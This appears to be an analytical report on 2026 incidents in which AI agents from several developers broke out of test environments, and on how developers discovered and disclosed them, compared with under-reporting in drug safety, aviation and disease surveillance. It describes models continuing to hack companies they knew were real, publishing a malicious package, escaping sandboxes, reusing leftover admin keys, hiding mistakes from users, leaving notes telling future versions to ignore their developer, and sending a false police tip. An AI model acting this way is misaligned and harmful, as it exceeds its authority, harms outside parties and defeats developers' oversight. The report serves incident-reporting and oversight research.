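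A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not allow it voluntarily.

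The criticism is fair about the scope and the editing but less fair about the data, because OpenAI eventually provided nearly all the relevant transcripts. The problem is that OpenAI did so voluntarily. It could have ended the investigation after two days, and a less cooperative company might have.

### OpenAI's response to criticism

In its published statements, OpenAI has responded to questions about its disclosure mainly by adding facts. It said in the first statement that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. A week later it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. The next day it promised that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their work, which they did.

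Accused of acting too late, the company admitted that it had missed early signals and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It did not offer future investigators the right to control their own text or choose which period they examine.

OpenAI also stressed that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI's production set-up cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The full protections did not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI deliberately runs these tests without them.

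On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that it had shut off the research prototype behind the attack. The next day, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. In August, OpenAI reported that agents using a different internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own server on 19 July, using keys and code left behind by the earlier agents. It said this model was from the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different later training and was not intended for release. The July statement was accurate about Hugging Face, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that the problem was confined to a single retired prototype.

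## Incidents that developers found or disclosed months later

OpenAI's 21 July statement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic found similar incidents in tests going back months, and the victims it could reach had not noticed them. Over the next eleven weeks, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents, some only after outsiders had found out. These cases give a rough idea of how much had gone unnoticed or unreported before July.

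### Anthropic's search of its past tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. On 23 July, the day the review began, staff found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet from a supposedly closed test, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents involving six runs.

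In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its test-environment supplier, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised each time that the system was real, but did not stop.
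- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

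The earliest of these incidents happened in April. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but it could not reach the third. It published its account on 30 July, a week after starting its review. That is fast, but the evidence had been in Anthropic's own transcripts for up to four months.

The search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records that METR had requested for an independent review, before METR had examined anything. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had disabled its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the set-up prevented this. It then got into an outsider's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's private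 information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known break-ins and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four incidents are a weak test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it set up the scan, so the scan may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

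Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. The July account of the three break-ins remained useful even though later experiments did not support its explanation, which is a good argument for publishing the facts early and labelling the explanation as provisional.

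### One testing partner, four companies

Irregular's faulty set-up also affected other developers. Irregular did not know about the fault until Anthropic's review and told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. One partner was AISI, and the other was probably Irregular, since Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* lists OpenAI among the companies with incidents in Irregular's tests.

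In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular and broken into an outside service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration and stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack. That distinction is relevant to judging the model's ability but matters little to the owner of the service.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins, and Google confirmed the report on 18 September. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Gemini guessed the password of a company that had the same name as a fictional target, and entered the other two companies' systems with credentials it found in public online repositories.

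Google said that Gemini had stopped each time once it identified the target as real. The company saw no need for an announcement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a generous interpretation, since the model stopped only after it had broken in and Google apparently learned of the break-ins from Irregular about two months later. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes a Google vice president as saying that the company had ensured that the three victims were informed, but she did not say when.

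The public learned of the Google case through an unlikely series of events. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and announced it. Anthropic then searched its records and told Irregular, which told Google, and a newspaper later found out. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Irregular's faulty setup might have stayed in use much longer. Relying on one testing company had exposed several developers to the same fault, but it also meant one developer's discovery could quickly reach the others.

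### The German wiki and OpenAI's disclosure framework

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

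Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard (2026), that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company said it made that choice because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

The first part of that reason reflects a gap in the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into either category. The second part is weaker, because if a company omits incidents that resemble earlier ones, outsiders cannot tell how often the behaviour occurred.

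OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. It includes cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. The process has four main steps:

1. An employee who notices a possible case flags it for investigation.
2. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether it needs further investigation.
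3. The safety and alignment teams decide whether the case warrants public disclosure.
4. If it does, OpenAI publishes a report, even if it cannot yet fully explain the behaviour.

More complex investigations that involve third parties have their own category. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged there.

The company released its first six reports on the same day. They included models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, uploaded files to create citations, and used websites or software repositories to communicate. The Indian Express gave the dates of three cases:

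- In October 2025, a model that OpenAI was testing on citing public information could not find what it needed. It uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite it.
- In April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble sharing files with one another, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link.
- In August 2026, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra wrote instructions telling itself to ignore its developer's instructions and take on a new persona. OpenAI said the public version had not done this.

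OpenAI warned that these individual cases are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, and that they do not cover all known cases or the full range of severity. Six examples chosen by the company cannot support an estimate of frequency. OpenAI could bring readers closer to an estimate by publishing how many transcripts it searched, how many cases employees flagged, and how many of those it decided not to disclose.

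An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that "the process remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI's own employees decide what to publish, and a report could embarrass the company. OpenAI says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, the framework makes disclosure easier but doesn't ensure that OpenAI would publish a case like the wiki.

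### Incidents on government websites

In some later cases, OpenAI's models broke into government websites in Australia and the United States, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The Australian incident, on 18 June, involved a Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

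Transluce, an outside laboratory, detected a crude and unsuccessful attack by AI agents on the US Department of Education's website. The agents were thought to be connected to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

Anthropic then extended its search to less serious incidents and to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. On 9 October it reported that models had exploited simple flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed limits on access to public data. It said these cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

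In one case, a model could not open the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The State Department said it had received 20 incomplete visa applications from an Anthropic model and had processed none of them.

On 18 July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and had not prohibited it from submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

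Accounts of the visa applications differ on the year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to 2026. Depending on the year, the 19 applications went unnoticed for either a few weeks or more than a year.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. Switching off access can prevent an incident, which searching old transcripts cannot do.

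### How long each step took

The first table gives the known dates, all in 2026 unless marked otherwise. A dash marks a gap.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Affected party told | Made public | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic |
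| Meta: break-in | — | Late July | — | August | Meta |
| Google: three break-ins | May | Late July | — | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | — | — |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | — | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: file upload | October 2025 | — | — | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: one visa form | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | The New York Times |
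| Anthropic: 19 visa forms | August 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | The New York Times |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police |

The second table gives the resulting delays in days. Where only the month is known, it shows the shortest and longest possible delay, counting "late" in a month as the 21st onwards and spring as March to May.

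| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: earliest of three break-ins | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | 182–242 | — | 1–60 | 213–272 |
| Meta: break-in | — | — | 1–41 | — |
| Google: three break-ins | 51–91 | — | 49–59 | 110–140 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 44–74 | 10–40 | — | — |
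| OpenAI: German wiki | — | — | — | 96–187 |
| OpenAI: file upload | — | — | — | 320–350 |
| Anthropic: one visa form | 113–152 | 8–17 | 9–18 | 131–161 |
| Anthropic: 19 visa forms, if 2026 | 21–60 | 8–17 | 9–18 | 39–69 |
| Anthropic: 19 visa forms, if 2025 | 386–425 | 8–17 | 9–18 | 404–434 |
| Anthropic: police tip | 72 | 9 | 11 | 83 |

In every case with enough dates to compare, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to tell the people affected once it knew. Philadelphia police were not told about the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. Requiring immediate notice after discovery would have shortened the delay by at most nine days, while a weekly scan that caught the tip would have shortened it by at least 65.

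Reporting was the larger problem with the wiki, which OpenAI knew about and chose not to disclose. Slow reporting also caused a substantial part of the delay at Google, which waited at least seven weeks after learning of the break-ins and then disclosed them only because a newspaper had the story.

These figures probably understate the usual reporting delay. A delay can be calculated only if someone publishes the date of discovery, and companies that disclose willingly are more likely to do that. The figures also omit recent incidents that nobody has found yet. An incident in November 2026 that went undetected for as long as Anthropic's fourth break-in would not be discovered until about the middle of 2027.

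### Why companies disclose, and why they hold back

A rival's disclosure can prompt a company to look for problems of its own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's statement and encouraged other developers to do the same. Anthropic also had something to gain from being compared with OpenAI. Its July report listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that Anthropic had found them through its own search.

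Affected parties and journalists put more direct pressure on companies to disclose incidents. Once a company has told a police force or a government department about an incident, it can no longer count on keeping it secret. The Philadelphia police made the false tip public themselves and criticised the delay. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

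Companies may also want the public to have the evidence. OpenAI said that decisions about the future of AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development at the time, and accounts of misbehaving models strengthened their case. This may influence which accounts a company emphasises, though it doesn't make the accounts false.

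Developers have reasons at least as strong for not disclosing incidents. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers prevent similar incidents, but they also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

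Openness can damage a company's reputation too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count mainly shows which company published the most detail, but a reader who took it as a ranking would conclude that Anthropic's models were by far the worst behaved. METR also included two incidents that companies shared anonymously, which suggests that some companies will report more if nobody can compare them with their rivals.

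The people affected may also want privacy. Anthropic said its October report left out the names of outside organisations because some had asked not to be named. Such requests are a good reason to withhold names, but not to conceal an incident.

A company's incentive to disclose an incident depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that being caught hiding an incident would harm the company three times as much as disclosing it. A company that considers only its own interests would then stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. The victim of a break-in may find traces of it, but a dangerous ability that appears only in a closed test leaves no traces outside the developer. Pressure from victims and the press is therefore least effective at getting developers to disclose these test results, which are the findings evaluators most need to share.

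Since July, companies have also had to deal with governments. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify any penalties.

### What further searching might find

Anthropic found more incidents as it widened its search. It found three break-ins in the first set of transcripts, a fourth in a batch it had missed, and a range of less serious incidents when it looked beyond cyber tests. It found no fifth break-in in 481 million transcripts, which suggests that its most serious cases of this kind are rare. The less serious ones may be much more common, and the October report covered only those that Anthropic had identified by then.

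The number of rows in the tables is not a fair way to compare companies, because it depends partly on which tests were searched. Irregular's warning alerted Google to its three break-ins, but it covered only one supplier's tests, not the rest of Google's. A developer that searched none of its old transcripts could have a shorter list than Anthropic despite having a worse record. To allow a fair comparison, companies would have to search similar kinds of tests with similar methods, then publish the number of runs searched as well as the incidents found.

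Searches are also more likely to find behaviour that leaves an obvious trace. A post on the blog thezvi discussed earlier cases in which OpenAI's models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. They had done so largely to tell people they had finished a task, which made the escapes easy to notice. If models also escaped for other reasons and told nobody, those cases could be missing from the record.

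## Under-reporting in medicine, aviation and disease surveillance

Researchers in medicine, aviation and public health have long worked with incomplete records and have found ways to estimate how much is missing. They compare routine reports with a more thorough search, compare the number of cases with a known number of patients or flights, or check how much two separate lists overlap. Most of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 came without any such check.

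### Reports of drug side effects

Drug trials enrol too few people to reveal every rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and often patients report reactions they suspect a drug caused. In the United States, manufacturers must report, but reporting is voluntary for health workers and patients. Health workers who report have some protection from civil lawsuits, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a survey of reporting systems by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025).

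Researchers measure under-reporting of adverse drug reactions by searching intensively for cases in a hospital or general practice, then counting how many had been reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, combined 37 such studies from 12 countries, regardless of method or setting. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

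Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. Staff at one Australian centre did much better, reporting 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

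Regulators therefore can't use the 94% as a fixed correction to their totals. The true number of reactions is about 6 times the number of reports if 82% go unreported, and 50 times if 98% do. The intensive searches probably miss some reactions too, which would make the real shortfall larger.

Researchers can also compare rates when the two sources cover different patients. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) divided the number of voluntary reports by daily doses sold, and the number of reactions in an active study by doses used. This works because a drug company knows how much it has sold.

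*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers, most of them surveys, to find out why health workers do not report. The table gives the share of papers that identified each reason and the average share of respondents who said it affected their reporting.

| Reason | Share of papers | Average share of respondents |
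|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how | 86% | 38% |
| Delay, lack of time or lack of interest | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and well understood | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

Fear of lawsuits ranks well below ignorance and delay among the reasons people give for not reporting, so legal protection alone would leave much of the under-reporting in place. However, these are people's own explanations, and a doctor may find it easier to admit to being busy than afraid. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the papers described the people who did not respond. Training increases reporting, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect fades, so health services have to repeat the training.

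### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

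In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect such near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else with a safety concern can send a report. Several things protect them:

- NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots, receives the reports and removes the names of people and companies.
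- The FAA, with certain exceptions, does not use the reports in enforcement.
- The FAA may waive a penalty, such as suspending a pilot's certificate, if the pilot has filed a report.

NASA says that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. It received more than 106,000 reports in 2023.

That total does not show how many near misses occurred. A rise in reports could mean more danger, more flights or more willingness to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample. The reports are valuable for the individual warnings they contain. A single report like the United crew's might have prevented the crash if it had been sent to every airline.

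Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. At least ten other systems supplemented the main reporting system. Air traffic staff, for instance, supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The reporting rate may be so much higher than for drug reactions partly because a bird strike often leaves visible evidence and seldom embarrasses the pilot.

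American railways tried to copy ASRS, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Since companies vary greatly in size, the 3% that joined may employ more than 3% of railway workers. Even so, the result shows that a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality do not guarantee participation.

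### Sentinel sites for infectious disease

Both systems depend on someone deciding to report. In sentinel surveillance, a health authority selects a small number of clinics, hospitals or laboratories and has them look for a disease in the same way every week. For influenza, doctors at a site might record every patient with a fever and a recent cough, send samples to a laboratory, and report the total number of patients they saw.

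Knowing the total number of patients lets researchers calculate a rate. Suppose a site sees 400 patients in a week, tests the 20 who have flu-like symptoms and gets 8 positive results. Influenza then accounts for 2% of visits. If the region's clinics had 50,000 visits that week and the site was typical, about 1,000 of those visits were for influenza. If the clinics' ordinary reports recorded 100 cases, they captured about 10% of the total.

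Staff at a sentinel site need less protection than pilots because they report patients' illnesses, not their own possible mistakes. Patients' privacy is the greater concern, so sites usually remove names or replace them with codes. Health authorities check completeness by counting how many sites send in their weekly figures and comparing the results with other records, such as hospital admissions.

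Sentinel sites that agree to take part may be better equipped than those that don't, and they miss sick people who stay at home. They are also poor at finding rare diseases. If a disease accounts for one visit in 100,000, a site with 400 visits a week has about an 81% chance of seeing no case in a year. Authorities therefore ask every doctor to report rare and dangerous diseases.

The same limits would apply to AI. Testing a few models thoroughly could show how much routine testing misses, but it would not replace a duty to report a rare and extreme capability wherever it appears.

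### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, notes that software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects their inspections missed.

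If the first list has n1 cases, the second has n2, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

The second search found m of the n1 cases on the first list, so its detection rate was about m/n1. If it found unlisted cases at the same rate, its n2 cases are about m/n1 of the total. Dividing n2 by m/n1 gives the formula.

Suppose two evaluators test the same AI model. One finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second evaluator found half of the first one's problems, so its own 10 are probably about half of the total:

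N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, which leaves about 4 that neither has found.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the evaluators had found 7 problems in common, the estimate would be 17, and if they had found 5 in common, it would be 24. A common correction for small samples, the Chapman estimator, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 19.4 here. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from the 16 problems already known to about 25.

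The correction also gives an estimate when the lists do not overlap, but that estimate may mean little. In an example in *Context Engineering*, one review found no defects and another found 12. The corrected estimate is 12, which would mean the second review found every defect, but nothing in the data supports that conclusion.

A more serious problem arises when evaluators use the same methods, because they then tend to find the same problems, which increases m and lowers the estimate. Suppose there are 20 problems and the evaluators again find 12 and 10, but 8 problems appear on both lists because the evaluators used similar prompts and tools. The estimate drops to 15. Together they have found 14 problems, so they would expect to have missed one when they had missed six. If all 10 of the second evaluator's problems were also on the first one's list, the estimate would be 12 and they would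 conclude that they had found everything.

The estimate can be too low because it omits problems that neither evaluator could find. For example, if neither fine-tunes the model, the estimate leaves out any abilities that only fine-tuning reveals. If the evaluators specialise in different fields, they share few findings and the estimate is too high. The method works best when both look for the same kinds of problem in different ways.

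METR and Redwood used similar reasoning in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They took 100 messages from the agents' message board and found a likely author for 99 of them in the transcripts they had. The board's contents did not depend on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so this was good evidence that the transcripts covered nearly all of the board's activity.

### What AI researchers have taken from these fields

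Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make.

| Design dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents or holding someone accountable |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, other outsiders or governments |
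| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

These choices affect one another. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them, so Wei and Heim suggest that reporting for learning and reporting for accountability may need separate systems. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This suggests that legal fears matter more than the reviews of drug reporting indicate, although the surveys asked different questions.

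Vague rules also reduce reporting. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the data were encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. OpenAI's undisclosed takeover of a German wiki similarly fit none of the categories in a European code.

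The fourth dimension is especially relevant to unexpected capabilities. Wei and Heim would call a dangerous ability that evaluators discover in a closed test a hazard, which becomes an incident only when it causes harm or nearly does. They note that some hazards may be visible only to expert testers and may need a separate reporting channel. A system for incidents alone would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not Anthropic's discovery that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws.

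Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS is a good model for AI. AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting with those of other policies, so their work is more useful for designing a system than for deciding whether to have one.

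Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University make a more definite proposal. They want AI developers to report a narrow class of severe events after a model's release, while users and other companies could voluntarily report less serious ones. The government would start with a short list of reportable events and revise it as it learned more. Reports would go through existing systems where possible. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would receive reports of AI failures in medical devices.

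Under this design, an actual event triggers the report, so companies have less room to decide how serious their own risks are. But the system starts only after deployment. The accompanying policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), argues that the most serious risks often do not emerge until then. Two events in 2026 weaken this argument, because a system limited to deployed models would have missed both. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking ability before release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never released.

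Disease surveillance is the model for Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They divide the life of a type of AI incident into six phases:

1. No evidence that it has occurred.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls.
4. A persistently high level without effective controls.
5. A persistent but lower level, with controls.
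6. Rare occurrence, with controls that work.

The first phase means only that nobody has recorded a case. To place an incident type in a phase, analysts adjust the number of reports for delays, media attention and how widely people use the technology.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report every collision and the miles they drive. They compared these records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for publication delays. When the researchers used each source to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives span 74. This discrepancy is unlikely to explain such a weak match.

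This is strong evidence against judging a danger by counting news stories, at least for self-driving cars. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' alternative, which is to have expert panels interpret the data. They show that someone who knows the industry can pick out important changes from the news reports, but they picked out the changes themselves after comparing the reports with the official records. A better test would use experts who had not seen those records.

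### How far the comparison with AI holds

Disease surveillance draws on thousands of clinics, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. Having so few companies makes it easier for a government to require all of them to report, but harder to keep a reporting company anonymous. An anonymous report can hide one pilot among thousands, but with five developers, the details of a test might identify the company immediately. If one of the five stayed silent, a fifth of the potential reporters would be missing. The developers are also not fully independent observers. Several used the same testing partner, Irregular, so their lists could have the same gaps.

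AI models also change between tests. A drug's composition usually stays the same for years, so reports from different years concern the same substance, but an AI developer may replace a checkpoint within weeks or fix the problems the first evaluator finds. In the earlier example, suppose the developer fixes 6 of the first evaluator's 12 problems before the second evaluator begins. The second evaluator finds half of the remaining 14, or 7, including 3 of the 6 unfixed problems on the first list. The formula then gives 12 × 7 / 3 = 28, although there were never more than 20 problems. Two evaluators need to test the same checkpoint to use this method.

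Deciding what to count cases against is harder still. Public health has patient visits and the drug industry has doses. Evaluators of AI models can use the number of runs, as AISI did when it reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators who find nothing should publish the number of trials, how they elicited the behaviour and how strongly repeated answers are correlated. Suppose an evaluator collects 10 answers to each of 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. By the paper's formula, those 1,000 answers are equivalent to only about 182 independent ones. The paper notes that laboratories already have all the data they need to report this.

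Capabilities have no such natural unit. One evaluator might list "hacking" as a single capability, while another divides it into 50 separate skills. An estimate that 4 dangerous capabilities remain undiscovered therefore means little unless the evaluators agree on what counts as one capability. Even then, they would not know from the estimate whether the missing capabilities were minor or catastrophic.

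AI evaluators have a large advantage over doctors because they can keep a complete transcript of every run, search it again later, and rerun the same checkpoint as often as they like. This lets them measure under-ascertainment directly by comparing what routine monitoring flagged with what a full search finds. AISI's July incident is a crude example. The alarm pointed to only one of the ten affected runs, so it missed 90%. That is close to the median under-reporting rate for drug reactions, but the match may be a coincidence, since this was a single incident and AISI cut it short after the first alarm.

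Findings about dangerous AI capabilities are also more sensitive than those in medicine or aviation. A report of a drug's side effects may hurt the manufacturer's sales, but it seldom helps anyone cause harm. A report of a model's new hacking ability can help attackers and rivals, and a government that sees military value in the ability may want to keep it secret. NASA can publish a pilot's account once it has removed the names, but an account of how a model broke into a network would still contain the dangerous details after the developer's name was removed. Software security is a closer comparison, because researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately before they tell the public.

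Evaluators could keep their findings private and still estimate how many problems they had missed. Two of them could give their lists to an organisation they both trust, which would match the entries and release only the three numbers in the formula, namely each evaluator's total and the number of problems both found. The totals alone would not be enough for this method, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that knowing which defects both inspectors found should make an estimate more precise. But to recognise that two entries describe the same problem, the organisation would need detailed descriptions, which are what developers and governments are most reluctant to hand over.

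## Confidentiality between developers and outside evaluators

Some outside evaluators already know the details that developers are most reluctant to share, because developers have let them test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. These agreements determine how much of their findings evaluators can share with other evaluators, governments and the public.

### What an evaluator agrees to

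An evaluator and a developer usually agree on what the evaluator can use, what it must keep secret, and whether the developer can review its report before publication. The secrecy terms often take the form of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies impose similar terms on most of the firms they work with, but in this case the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

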